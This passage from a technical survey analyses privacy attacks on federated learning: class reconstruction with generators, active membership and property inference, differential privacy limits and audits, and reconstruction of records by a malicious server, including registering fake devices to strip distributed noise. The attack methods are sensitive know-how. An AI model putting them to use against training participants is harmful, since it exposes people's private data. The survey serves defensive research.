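- If it contains photos of Alice, the attacker generates a face that resembles her. Even a rough likeness could reveal that she wears glasses or has brown hair.

Record-level noise hides whether a particular photo of Alice was in the training data, but an attacker who can generate a photo that looks almost the same doesn't need the original. Hitaj and colleagues ask whether people would use a system that let casual users recover images effectively indistinguishable from those in other people's picture folders.

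Melis and colleagues doubt that a classifier should, or even can, prevent its users from learning what a member of a class looks like. If one class is Bob and Bob wears glasses, a good model of Bob may have to reflect that. They are more concerned about facts that the task does not require, such as Alice appearing in some of the photos that Bob contributes to a gender classifier. But they also write that leaking images of individuals is a breach even if nobody can trace the images to a participant. It is not obvious why a recognizable likeness of Bob should be treated so differently.

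Whether the goal is achievable is partly an empirical question. Torp and colleagues trained face recognition models to rely on invisible patterns, and these models were much harder to invert. A model that recognizes Bob therefore does not necessarily let an attacker reconstruct his face.

### The comparison with encryption

Hitaj and colleagues stress that their attack does not break differential privacy. "There is nothing wrong with DP per se", they write, but record-level protection is not enough in collaborative learning. They compare this protection to encryption that is secure only against a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker can obtain encryptions of any messages and tries to learn about someone else's encrypted message.

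A stronger attacker can also submit encrypted messages and see what they decrypt to. Some schemes that withstand the weaker attacker fail against this one. Suppose a scheme hides each bit of a message by combining it with a random bit, so that flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. An attacker can intercept an encrypted message, flip one bit, submit the altered copy for decryption, and flip that bit back in the result to recover the original message. The proof of security against the weaker attacker is still correct, but the scheme was the wrong choice for a situation where attackers can have messages decrypted.

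The comparison is a useful warning that a valid guarantee can be inadequate, but it is misleading about the reason. Record-level differential privacy limits what an active attacker can learn about a record. It does not protect the class, and a passive attacker can learn about the class too. A closer parallel is message length, which ordinary encryption doesn't hide from either kind of attacker. Hiding the length requires padding the message, just as hiding everything on a device requires a device-level guarantee. Hitaj and colleagues themselves suggest protecting whole users or devices.

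Dwork and Naor also point out that the recipient of an encrypted message has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but no such key separates the legitimate user of a statistical database from the attacker, because they can be the same person looking at the same answers. The attacker in collaborative learning is in a similar position, since it is a participant that has to receive the shared model to train it.

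### One participant per class

According to Melis and colleagues, the active attack works by making the shared model's representation of a class overfit to one participant's data. The attack assumes that this participant holds all the training data for the class, and Melis and colleagues knew of no deployment where that was true.

Researchers have since designed systems for this situation. Yu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels*, studied training in which each user has data from a single class, and gave face recognition and speaker identification as examples. Aggarwal, Zhou and Jain (2021), in *FedFace*, used federated learning to improve a face recognition model where each phone holds images of only its owner's face. *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels by Exploring Label Correlations* (2024) adds fingerprints and irises as possible data.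 These papers make the assumption look much less artificial, although they are research proposals and so don't show that Melis and colleagues were wrong about deployments.

The method that Yu and colleagues propose would also block the 2017 attack in its original form. Their network converts an image x into a list of numbers g(x), and each class c has its own list w_c. The model's score for the class is

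score for class c = w_c · g(x)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. In ordinary federated learning, every participant downloads the lists for all classes. Yu and colleagues consider these lists highly sensitive because they could help to identify users, so each user receives only the shared network and the list for their own class.

The 2017 attacker uses the score for Alice to train its generator, but an attacker cannot compute that score without Alice's list. Inventing a class would not directly affect Alice's training either, because her phone only moves her own list and the network's output for her photos closer together. The server separately pushes different users' lists apart, since otherwise they could all become identical.

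The server still holds every list, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal privacy guarantee unless users add noise. But the design weakens the argument that a good classifier must reveal its classes. The complete system needs Alice's features to recognize her, but the other participants don't need access to them.

### Digits, faces and a rare disease

Handwritten digits are the example that best supports Melis and colleagues' argument. An attacker who reconstructs a typical 3 learns only what a 3 usually looks like, which is common knowledge. Even so, if one participant held all the 3s, a participant-level differential privacy guarantee would limit how well the model could learn them, because it limits each participant's influence whether or not that influence is harmful. A reconstructed 3 could reveal something personal if one person had written all the 3s and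 the image showed their handwriting.

The situation is different when each class is one person, as in the 2017 experiment, where 40 honest participants each held photos of a different face. Had Alice stayed out, the model would have had no examples of her, and the attacker could not have used it to generate her face. This disclosure therefore depends on Alice taking part, whereas the smoker's premiums rise either way. Her face also stays the same when she moves house, while a prediction of her ethnicity might change. The usual defence of statistical inference does not cover this case, and Hitaj and colleagues have the better argument. Record-level differential privacy does not address the problem because it compares training on all ten of Alice's photos with training on nine, which still show what she looks like. How much harm results depends on other facts, such as whether the attacker knows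 whose face it has generated and whether Alice already has dozens of photos online.

Whether privacy is violated is harder to judge when the class is a rare disease. Suppose one hospital holds the records of all 30 known patients, one record each, and 28 of the patients have a certain mutation. Generated records would probably show the mutation too, which is the kind of medical knowledge the model is supposed to learn. But someone who knows that a neighbour has the disease can now be about 93% confident that they have the mutation.

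If the neighbour is one of the 28 and had withheld their record, the mutation rate among the remaining patients would still have been about 93% (27 of 29). By the standard of Dwork and Roth, the neighbour lost almost no privacy by taking part. Han and Wang object to this standard in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*. They argue that accurate inferences from other people's records can disclose private information about an individual, and that differential privacy merely assumes that such inferences are not violations. Calculating ε cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whether people have a privacy claim over facts that other people's data reveals about them.

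The other definitions are also less helpful here. Nasr and colleagues need a comparison dataset, but there are no other patients from whom to build one. Melis and colleagues make an exception when the training data includes every member of the class, because the features of the class are then also those of the training data.

Small groups can also share traits by chance. If most of the 30 patients come from one village, generated records might show that as well. Dwork and Roth give the example of an urgent-care centre, whose records for a single day may contain only a few different diagnoses. Anyone who knows that a neighbour went there that day can narrow down the neighbour's diagnosis without knowing which record is theirs.

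Dwork and Roth also describe genetic studies that published how common certain variants were among patients with a disease. Someone with a person's DNA could in theory use these figures to work out whether that person was among the patients. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, ended public access to such figures from studies they fund. Dwork and Roth consider this a difficult problem even for differential privacy, because the studies publish up to a million measurements about relatively few people.

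For the rare disease, the natural unit of privacy is the patient, including all of their slides and scans. A guarantee that hid everything the hospital holds would also keep the model from learning to diagnose the disease. Noise that protects each patient could still let the model learn, although with only 30 patients it may obscure what they have in common.

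## Active and passive inference about records and properties, with and without noise

Melis and colleagues regard membership inference as the basic privacy violation in collaborative learning, but they doubt that reconstructing a class breaches privacy. In experiments without noise, attackers who manipulated training identified members a few percentage points more accurately than attackers who only watched. Record-level differential privacy sets the same limit for both kinds of attacker. At the privacy budgets common in deep learning, that limit still permits almost perfect attacks, although the attacks researchers have tried against DP-SGD do much worse. Attackers can also infer properties of a participant's data, and noise that hides single records has done little to stop them.

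### Raising the loss on a target record

Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training records, so by the end of training each record's gradient is usually small. Records the model has never seen tend to have larger gradients. Nasr and colleagues built a membership attack on this difference. The attacker has a copy of the record in question and computes its loss and gradient on several successive versions of the shared model. A second neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the record was in the training data. To train this network, the attacker needs some records that it knows are in the data and some that it knows are not.

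The attack is passive so far. In the active version, the attacker also changes its local parameters before uploading them:

new parameters = old parameters + γ × gradient of the loss on the target record

This is gradient descent in reverse, with step size γ, and it makes the model worse at classifying the target record. The server averages the change into the shared model, which every participant then downloads.

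Suppose the target is Jane Smith's slide and the attacker raises the model's loss on it from 0.1 to 2. If a hospital has the slide in its training data, the unusually large loss produces a large gradient, and the next round of training lowers the loss sharply, perhaps to 0.3. If no hospital has it, only training on other slides can lower the loss, perhaps to 1.8. Repeating this in every round makes the two cases easier to tell apart, and the attacker can target many records at once. The invented class in the 2017 attack also works by making the victim's gradients larger, but that attack targets a whole class instead of one record.

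A malicious server can apply the same step to the model it sends out. It can also isolate a participant by withholding everyone else's updates. The participant then trains alone without knowing it, and its model stores more information about its own records because averaging no longer reduces their influence.

### How much the manipulation adds

Nasr and colleagues tested these attacks on federated averaging with four participants and no noise. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, Texas100 contains hospital discharge records, and Purchase100 contains shopping histories. AlexNet and DenseNet are image networks. The table shows how often each attacker correctly classified records as members or non-members. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

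| Data | Participant, passive | Participant, active | Server, passive | Server, raising the loss | Server, isolating | Server, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| Texas100 | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| Purchase100 | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% |

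On DenseNet, raising the loss improved a participant's accuracy from 72.2% to 76.7% and the server's from 79.2% to 82.1%. In the full results, the server reached 84.3% by isolating the participant and 87.3%, its best result, by also raising the loss. The paper's introduction instead attributes the 87.3% to isolation.

The attacker's position in the system matters at least as much as whether it manipulates training. A passive server did as well as an active participant on Texas100 and better on the other three tasks, because the server receives each participant's update separately.

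Raising the loss added between 2.9 and 4.5 percentage points. The researchers tested the active attacks on 100 members and 100 non-members, which gives a single test a standard error of about three points. For a passive attack on AlexNet by one of four participants, the paper reports 73.1% in one place and 76.7% in another, a larger difference than the 3.2 points added by raising the loss. However, raising the loss helped in all eight comparisons, so the advantage is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

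The number of participants and the choice of observed epochs changed the results much more. A passive participant's accuracy against AlexNet fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. A passive server reached only 57.4% when it observed five of the first 25 epochs, but 85.1% when it observed five between epochs 100 and 300. The model learns general features early in training and begins to fit unusual records only later.

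The set-up favoured the attacker, who already knew thousands of the training records. The participants' CIFAR-100 images also overlapped, because the dataset was too small to give each participant 30,000 different images. The attacks were weaker on Texas100 and Purchase100, where the participants' records did not overlap.

With text or location data, an attacker may not need to manipulate anything, because the gradient can show directly which words or places appeared in a batch, as in the keyboard example. Melis and colleagues used this to test whether a person's location history had helped to train a gender classifier. They counted a history as a member if all its places appeared together in at least one batch. The test found every member, but it also misidentified some non-members. With batches of 100 histories, 99% of the histories it identified as members had been used in training, but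 this fell to 62% with batches of 2,000.

### Inferring a property of someone else's data

Suppose two participants train a gender classifier on photos of faces, and one wants to know which of the other's batches show people wearing glasses. In the passive attack by Melis and colleagues, the attacker needs its own photos with and without glasses. In each round, it computes gradients on batches of both kinds using the current shared model, and labels them to train a small classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The attacker then subtracts the previous shared model and its own update from the new shared model to get the other participant's update, and applies the classifier to it.

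The attack works because the early layers of a network learn to separate faces by many visible features, including some the task does not need. On a public collection of face photos, the attack detected batches of people in sunglasses with an AUC of 100% and in ordinary glasses with an AUC of 94%. Sunglasses had almost no correlation with gender in this data.

An attacker can also learn when the training data changes. Melis and colleagues trained a gender classifier on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photos, and included photos of two people only in certain rounds. The attacker's scores for those two people were highest in the rounds that contained their photos, while the score for a third person who never appeared stayed very low. If photos of someone first appear just after a participant returns from a trip, the timing could reveal who was there.

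In the active attack, the attacker gives its local copy of the model a second task, which is to recognize the property. It trains on a combined loss:

loss = α × (loss on the main task) + (1 − α) × (loss on the property)

The attacker uploads the gradients of this combined loss, which push the shared model's representations of data with and without the property further apart. The honest participant's gradients then also differ more between the two kinds of batch, so the attacker's classifier can distinguish them more easily. Because the attacker sends no malformed messages, Melis and colleagues still call it "honest-but-curious" in the cryptographic sense, but it is active because it alters its updates to make others reveal more.

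They tested this attack with two participants and a gender classifier trained on FaceScrub. The attacker tried to detect one person whose photos made up half of a single batch. The paper treats α = 0 as the passive attack, and the AUC rose as α increased from there. At α = 0.7, the last layer of the shared model grouped that person's photos more tightly than under the passive attack.

The printed formula and the figure appear to use α in opposite senses. In the formula, α multiplies the loss on the main task, so α = 0 would mean training only on the property, and α = 1 would be the passive attack. The results make sense if α is instead the weight of the property task, because the attacker would then have learned more as it increased that weight.

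This evidence is narrow because the active test covered only one person and two participants. With more participants, Melis and colleagues tested only passive attacks. The AUC for two properties of the face photos fell to about 80% with 12 participants. Under federated averaging with three and five participants, the passive attack detected two people's photos but failed for two others, including the person in the active test. Active manipulation might have helped in those failed cases.

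### Why the guarantee also covers an active attacker

Consider two training runs, one with Jane Smith's slide and one without it. An active attacker chooses its messages, but it can base them only on what it has already seen. If it has seen the same messages in both runs, it therefore behaves the same way in both, and the slide can affect only the noisy gradients that the hospital sends next. For a complete sequence of messages, the ratio between its probabilities in the two runs is

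(ratio in round 1) × (ratio in round 2) × … × (ratio in the last round)

Each ratio compares the probabilities of the hospital's noisy update with and without the slide, given everything that came before. The attacker's choices cancel out. Clipping limits the slide's contribution to a length of C for any model the hospital receives, including one the attacker has tampered with, so the privacy calculation for each round still holds.

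Manipulation can still help the attacker, as with an invented class. If the model already classifies a slide confidently, raising the loss on that slide can increase its contribution up to C, which the privacy calculation already assumes. An active attacker can therefore push leakage from its typical level towards the worst case, but not beyond it.

The guarantee requires correct clipping, correct noise, and an ε that covers all the rounds. If two hospitals hold the same slide and each guarantees ε, the slide has a guarantee of only 2ε against an attacker who sees both sets of updates.

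### How accurate an attack can be

The definition of differential privacy translates directly into limits on membership inference. Let D include the target record and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the outputs that lead the attacker to answer "member". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of that answer under D, and the false positive rate (FPR) is its probability under D′. The definition then gives

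TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Swapping the datasets and using the outputs that lead to "non-member" gives the matching limit for the true negative rate (TNR) and false negative rate (FNR):

TNR ≤ e^ε × FNR + δ

Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR. Since FPR = 1 − TNR and FNR = 1 − TPR, adding the two limits gives

balanced accuracy ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1)

*UniAud* (2025), which describes a method for auditing private training, states the same limits in terms of the two error rates. The table ignores δ. Its last column shows how many members an attacker can find if it mistakes only one non-member in 1,000 for a member.

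| ε | Highest balanced accuracy | Highest TPR when FPR is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, no attacker, passive or active, can exceed 73% accuracy in guessing whether a record was used in training. At ε = 8, the guarantee barely limits attackers. At values in between, it can still prevent confident accusations. For example, at ε = 3 an attacker could in principle be right about 95% of the time, but it could identify at most 2% of members while wrongly accusing no more than 0.1% of non-members.

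The noise may also protect a record better than ε alone suggests. In the MNIST example with ε = 1.26, this formula caps an attacker's accuracy at 78%, but the Gaussian noise limits even a worst-case attacker to about 55%.

These limits don't apply to a property that many records share, because the differential privacy guarantee is weaker for a group of records than for a single record.

### Membership attacks on noisy training

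In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) reran the membership attacks of Nasr and colleagues with noise, using the same code and again four participants. For local noise, each participant ran DP-SGD on its own records, with ε = 8.6. For central noise, the server clipped each participant's whole update and added noise to the combined result, which gave a participant-level guarantee with ε = 5.8. Both used δ = 0.00001. Naseri and colleagues chose these budgets by first looking for settings that kept the model reasonably accurate.

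Each cell in the table gives the passive attacker's accuracy followed by the active attacker's. The active server both isolates its target and raises the loss. There are no server results for central noise because that method assumes a trusted server.

| Data | Attacker | No noise | Local noise | Central noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Participant | 73%, 75% | 52%, 55% | 58%, 52% |
| CIFAR-100 | Server | 84%, 91% | 58%, 53% | – |
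| Purchase100 | Participant | 65%, 68% | 58%, 54% | 53%, 55% |
| Purchase100 | Server | 71%, 82% | 51%, 62% | – |
| Texas100 | Participant | 62%, 66% | 56%, 58% | 54%, 52% |
| Texas100 | Server | 65%, 71% | 55%, 59% | – |

Both kinds of noise brought most attacks close to guessing. Without noise, the active attacker did better than the passive one in all six comparisons, but with noise it did better in only five of nine. The largest remaining advantage was for a server attacking Purchase100 with local noise, where manipulation raised accuracy from 51% to 62%.

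Clipping alone did not achieve this. When the server only clipped the updates, an active participant's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 75% to 74%. Noise was necessary, and it made the models less accurate:

| Data | No noise | Local noise | Central noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 82% | 68% | 69% |
| Purchase100 | 84% | 65% | 70% |
| Texas100 | 56% | 48% | 45% |

The 82% for CIFAR-100 is surprisingly high, because Naseri and colleagues used AlexNet, and the pre-trained AlexNet that Nasr and colleagues attacked classified only 44% of new images correctly. It is therefore hard to judge how much the noise lowered accuracy on that dataset.

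The guarantee does not explain why the attacks failed, since ε = 8.6 permits an attack accuracy of 99.98%. Naseri and colleagues note that the noise worked better than theory suggests. Their results show that moderate noise defeats this attack, which its designers had not adapted to noisy gradients. A stronger attack might do better without violating the guarantee.

A more recent paper, *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026), found the same pattern when it tested three attacks that do not interfere with training. Without noise, the best attack was 61% accurate. With noise, two did no better than guessing at every privacy budget tested, and the third was close to guessing at ε = 6 and ε = 3.

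Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026) found a harsher trade-off on Texas100 in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*. Central DP-SGD either lowered accuracy moderately but left some membership leakage, or removed the leakage but lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

Because of this cost, Kuehne-Schlinkert proposes that a trusted server look for active attackers instead of relying on noise alone. In each round, the server sends every participant a secret batch of 16 examples and asks for a fingerprint of the shared model's gradient on them. A participant that has altered its copy of the model returns the wrong fingerprint. The method caught two kinds of active attack every time, including a GAN attack, with no false alarms. It cannot reliably detect a passive attacker, whose only trace is the extra time its calculations take. An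 active attacker can also evade it completely by using an unaltered copy of the model to answer and manipulating another.

### Property attacks on noisy training

Naseri and colleagues also tested the property attack of Melis and colleagues. Between 5 and 30 participants trained a gender classifier, and the attacker tried to infer the race of people in another participant's photos. Only the attacker and its target had photos with the property. The table shows the attacker's AUC.

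| Participants | No noise | Local noise, ε = 10.7 | Central noise, ε = 8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| 10 | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| 20 | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| 30 | 48% | 47% | 45% |

Neither kind of noise protected the target much. Adding participants worked far better, because each one dilutes the target's updates. With 30 participants, the attack did no better than guessing, even without noise.

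Local noise failed, as one would expect, because it guarantees privacy only at the level of individual records. Central noise in this experiment protects whole participants, so it should limit property inference if the privacy budget is small enough. A budget of ε = 8.1 was too large. With ten participants and ε = 4.7, the gender classifier was right only 57% of the time, compared with 89% without noise. Naseri and colleagues found no setting in which central noise both stopped the attack and left a useful model.

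### A dishonest server against noisy data

A server that designs its model around one target record can do much better than the attacks of Nasr and colleagues. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs only one round. The server trains one neuron in the second layer to respond only to the target record, then sends the altered model to a participant. The neuron's gradient is exactly zero if it stays inactive for every record in a batch, so if the gradient is not zero, the server concludes that the target was in the batch. Without noise, the attack was right almost 100% of the time on three image datasets. The altered parameters had much the same distribution as normal ones, so a participant could not have detected the alteration from the distribution.

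Participants then added noise to their data before training, instead of to the gradients. A public network first converted each image into 512 numerical features. A method called BitRand encoded these features as bits and flipped some at random. The attacker running the server knew the method, so they trained their neuron to respond to many noisy versions of the target.

The experiments used privacy budgets (ε) from 1 to 10. The attack was right about 99% of the time at ε of 9 or more, and at least 77% of the time at ε of 5 or more. At ε of 3 and 4, its accuracy was still at least 67% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, 62% on CIFAR-10 and 58% on ImageNet. At ε of 1 and 2, the noise severely reduced the model's accuracy on its ordinary task.

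These results are consistent with the limit on membership inference accuracy, which is 95.3% at ε = 3 and 99.3% at ε = 5. The results for a second method, OME, appear to contradict it. The attack on OME was right about 90% of the time or more for every ε from 1 to 10, but no attack can exceed 73.1% accuracy if ε = 1 is a valid guarantee for a whole record.

The likely explanation is that OME's stated ε is wrong. In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, a parameter α largely controls how often bits flip, while ε is divided by the total number of bits. With α = 10 and ε = 1, a 1 in an even position stays a 1 with probability 10/11, while a 0 becomes a 1 with probability of about 1/11. A reported 1 is therefore about ten times as likely when the true bit is 1 as when it is 0. That bit alone requires an ε of at least 2.3, and each record has at least 512 bits. The formula also explains why neither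 the attack's success nor the model's accuracy changed much between ε = 1 and ε = 10.

BitRand's stated budgets are doubtful too. Its printed formula sets only an upper limit on α, and the method stops flipping bits as α approaches zero. Even at the upper limit, with ε = 1 and ten bits per feature, a reported 1 in the first bit of a feature is about 2.4 times as likely if the true bit is 1. A guarantee covering two records that differ in that bit for all 512 features would then need an ε of about 450. If the code follows these formulas, the experiments show that an active server can defeat the two kinds of noise tested, but they provide little evidence about how it would fare against a valid record-level guarantee.

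Nguyen and colleagues also argue that a server could defeat DP-SGD by averaging out the noise in the neuron's gradient over many rounds. They calculate that fewer than 100 rounds would be enough with ε of 8 or more. But the noise in their calculation gives that ε for a single round, and under simple composition, an ε of 8 per round would total 800 over 100 rounds. Their argument is a good reason to check that a stated privacy budget covers all of training, but it does not break a guarantee with that coverage.

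The suggestion to speed up the averaging by using several neurons would not help if participants clip the whole gradient to norm C, as DP-SGD requires. When the record's contribution is spread evenly over K neurons, it is at most C/√K in each, and averaging over them reduces the noise by the same factor of √K.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, analysed an attack from 2024 that replaces the trained neuron with one that the server can write down directly. It responds only when an input lies within a small distance of the target. They proved a minimum level of success for this attack under local noise:

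TPR + TNR − 1 ≥ 1 − P × (n + m − 1) / (m − 1)

Here n is the number of records, m is the number of values that a noisy record can take, and P is the probability that noise moves a record out of its small neighbourhood. The attack can fail if the noise moves the target away or moves another record close to where the target would be.

For example, randomized response, a classical form of local noise, reports the true value with probability e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1) and otherwise picks one of the other m − 1 values at random. With 100 records, 1,000 possible values and ε = 8, it keeps the true value 75% of the time, and the theorem guarantees a balanced accuracy of at least 86%. With ε = 1, it keeps the true value only 0.3% of the time, and the theorem guarantees nothing, but that much noise would also make the data nearly useless for training. The theorem is compatible with differential privacy because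 it sets a lower bound on the success of one attack, while differential privacy sets an upper bound for all attacks.

### What a failed attack can show

Membership inference can also serve as a test. Bai and colleagues mention using it to check whether a platform has really deleted someone's record. Researchers also use it to audit differential privacy, by rearranging the limit on true positives:

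ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack reaches a true positive rate of 60% with a false positive rate of 1%, the real ε must be at least 4.1. A system that claims ε = 1 would have an error in its code or its proof.

A weak attack gives a much smaller lower bound on ε. The active participant's 76.7% accuracy against DenseNet shows only that ε was at least about 1.2, assuming its two error rates were equal, although training without noise has no finite ε. By the same calculation, an accuracy of 55%, as in some of Naseri and colleagues' noisy runs, shows only that ε was at least 0.2, and the real value could be much larger.

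The number of tests also limits what an audit can demonstrate. Suppose an attack classifies 100 members and 100 non-members correctly. At 95% confidence, either error rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the audit demonstrates an ε of only about 3.5. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a set of auditing tools, obtains stronger results by letting the attacker abstain on records it is unsure of. In one example with artificial scores, the best setting used 249 correct guesses and demonstrated an ε of about 5.4.

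*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection and Availability* (2026) combines evidence from several attacks to estimate a range of plausible values for ε, without assuming that any of the attacks is the strongest possible. An audit of collaborative learning should include attacks that manipulate training, because a record that contributes little to honest updates may contribute much more once an attacker raises its loss.

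## Reconstruction of individual records by a malicious server or participant

A gradient can contain enough information to recover an exact copy of a training record. A server that only observes training can search for data that would produce the gradient it received. If it also alters the model, it can make single records stand out in the gradient, and one recent attack recovered thousands of records from a single participant. Differential privacy can prevent reconstruction, but some systems add much less noise than their stated ε requires, and others rely on noise from devices that the attacker may control.

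### Searching for data that matches a gradient

Suppose a hospital computes a gradient g on one slide and sends it to the server. The server knows the model, so it can compute the gradient for any image it likes. It starts with an image x′ made of random noise and a guessed label y′, then changes them step by step to reduce

‖(gradient for x′ and y′) − g‖²

A passive attacker can try to reconstruct a training slide by gradient inversion, which adjusts a candidate input x′ until its gradient closely matches the one the participant shared. At that point, x′ often looks like the slide. The label is often easy to find, because the gradient of the loss with respect to a class's score is negative only for the correct class.

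Reconstructing a record from its gradient by search is unreliable. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, recovered a recognizable MNIST digit this way, but they had chosen starting model parameters that kept the search stable. In their other experiments, the search often stalled or diverged, and it had serious trouble with larger or colour images.

Batching makes individual records harder to reconstruct because the server receives only the average gradient. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) reports that early passive attacks worked on batches of at most about 50 images, and even then produced noisy copies. A passive method from 2024 recovers records exactly, but only from batches of up to about 25, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with batch size.

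### Altering the model to isolate a record

Many networks contain a fully connected layer. Each neuron in it multiplies the inputs x by weights w, adds a number b called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let r be the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. For a single record that activates the neuron,

gradient for w = r × x

gradient for b = r

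Dividing the gradient for w by the gradient for b gives x exactly. If two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.8 and r is 0.5, the server receives gradients of 0.1 and 0.4 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 0.2 and 0.8.

With a batch, the division gives a weighted average of all the records that activate the neuron, and an average of 16 photos reveals very little. But records that leave the neuron inactive contribute nothing, so a malicious server can look for weights and biases that make a neuron respond to just one record. The trap weights method leaves this partly to chance, giving the neurons random weights in which the negative values are larger in magnitude than the positive ones, so most records leave most neurons inactive.

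Diana and colleagues replaced chance with a systematic search. For each neuron, the inputs at which w·x + b equals zero form a flat boundary, or hyperplane, between the records that activate the neuron and those that do not. Changing b moves this boundary through the data without turning it. The attack works as follows:

1. The server sends the participant a model and stores the gradients it gets back.
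2. In the next round, it changes only the biases, which moves the boundaries.
3. If moving a boundary changes the gradient, at least one record lies between the old and new positions. The server tests positions in between until it has isolated each record.
4. It computes one record by division, subtracts that record's contribution from the next gradient, and continues through the data.

The subtraction works only if a record contributes the same amount every time. The server ensures this by setting large biases in the final layer, which make the model give every class nearly the same probability.

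On smartphone motion recordings, the attack used a layer of 1,000 neurons to recover 99.98% of a participant's 4,096 records in 50 rounds, while trap weights recovered 2.2%. On ImageNet photographs, it recovered the whole batch within ten rounds at every batch size tested. Diana and colleagues also proved why methods like trap weights do badly on large batches. A single flat boundary can separate a record from all the others only if the record lies on the outer edge of the data. For several common distributions with a fixed number of features, the share of such records falls towards zero as the dataset grows.

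The attack requires the participant to compute one gradient on its entire dataset in each round, and the server to select the same participant repeatedly. Federated averaging breaks the first condition because participants take many local steps, and Diana and colleagues leave that case to future work. The attack also assumes that the participant adds no noise. Secure aggregation would not stop it, since the server could still recover the records from the combined gradient, though it might not know whose they were. The only robust defence Diana and colleagues know of is local differential privacy.

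Many attacks of this kind insert an extra layer at the front of the network, which participants might notice. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing only the weights and biases. The server uses an existing fully connected layer, often deep inside the network. Dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients gives the layer's input, which earlier layers have computed from the image, so the server still has to work backwards to the image. These intermediate values are often fewer than the pixels, so many images would fit them. ARES picks the image with the most zeros after a transformation like those used in image compression.

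This works only for data with such a compact description, which most photographs, text and sound have. In tests on five image datasets, one text dataset and one audio dataset, ARES achieved up to seven times the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of earlier attacks. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of how closely a copy matches the original.

### A participant that slows down training

An ordinary participant cannot choose the shared model's parameters, but it can influence them. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "maliciously curious" participant that uses this influence to reconstruct other participants' data. The participant calculates the combined update from successive shared models, then searches for a set of images that would have produced it. A generator trained in advance limits the search to plausible images.

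Gradient inversion tends to work better early in training, so the attacker also sends harmful updates to keep the model poorly trained. It can simply reverse the sign of its own gradient. In tests with ten participants, reversing the sign lowered the model's final accuracy on MNIST from 81% to 48% and tended to produce more accurate reconstructions than the other forms of sabotage.

Servers often defend against sabotage with robust aggregation, which discards unusual updates or gives them less weight, but this can help an attacker reconstruct records. For example, a rule called Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, so with ten participants the new model reflects the data of only one. Yue and colleagues found that a poorly chosen defence could improve the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15% compared with no defence.

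Participants added noise through local differential privacy, with an ε of 3.3, 1.7 or 1.2. During the first 20 rounds, stronger noise lowered the attacker's error, apparently because it also slowed training. Later, the strongest noise raised the error.

These results do not show that the guarantee failed. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about one record, but it does not ensure that noise will raise the average error over many images. The errors are also large. After ten rounds without any defence, the typical error per pixel on MNIST was between 0.25 and 0.29, depending on how the model started and whether the attacker interfered. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who always guessed the average of all MNIST images would have an error of about 0.26. Some of the printed reconstructions look like digits, but that may reflect what digits look like in general,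 which a record-level guarantee does not protect.

### Noise that depends on other devices

Differential privacy limits reconstruction directly. Let p be the probability that an attacker would produce a copy of a record by luck if the record were not in the data. If the record is in the data, then

probability of a copy ≤ e^ε × p + δ

If p is one in a million and ε is 8, the attacker succeeds at most about 0.3% of the time, ignoring δ. An ε of 8 barely limits membership inference, but it can prevent an attacker from reconstructing a detailed photo from scratch, because p is tiny in that case. It offers much less protection if the attacker already has most of the photo, or if recovering any typical member of the class counts as success.

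The guarantee holds only if someone adds enough noise. Suppose the full noise has standard deviation σC, where C is the clipping bound. Under distributed differential privacy, each of M participants adds a share with standard deviation

σC / √(M − 1)

With 100 participants, each participant's share of the noise is about a tenth of σC. Any 99 shares add up to full-size noise, and secure aggregation is supposed to hide the individual updates.

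Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues showed in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) how a server can remove this protection without breaking the cryptography. The server usually decides who takes part in each round, and it can register fake devices. It selects one victim and 99 fake devices that all send zeros. The total is then the victim's update plus the victim's own share of the noise.

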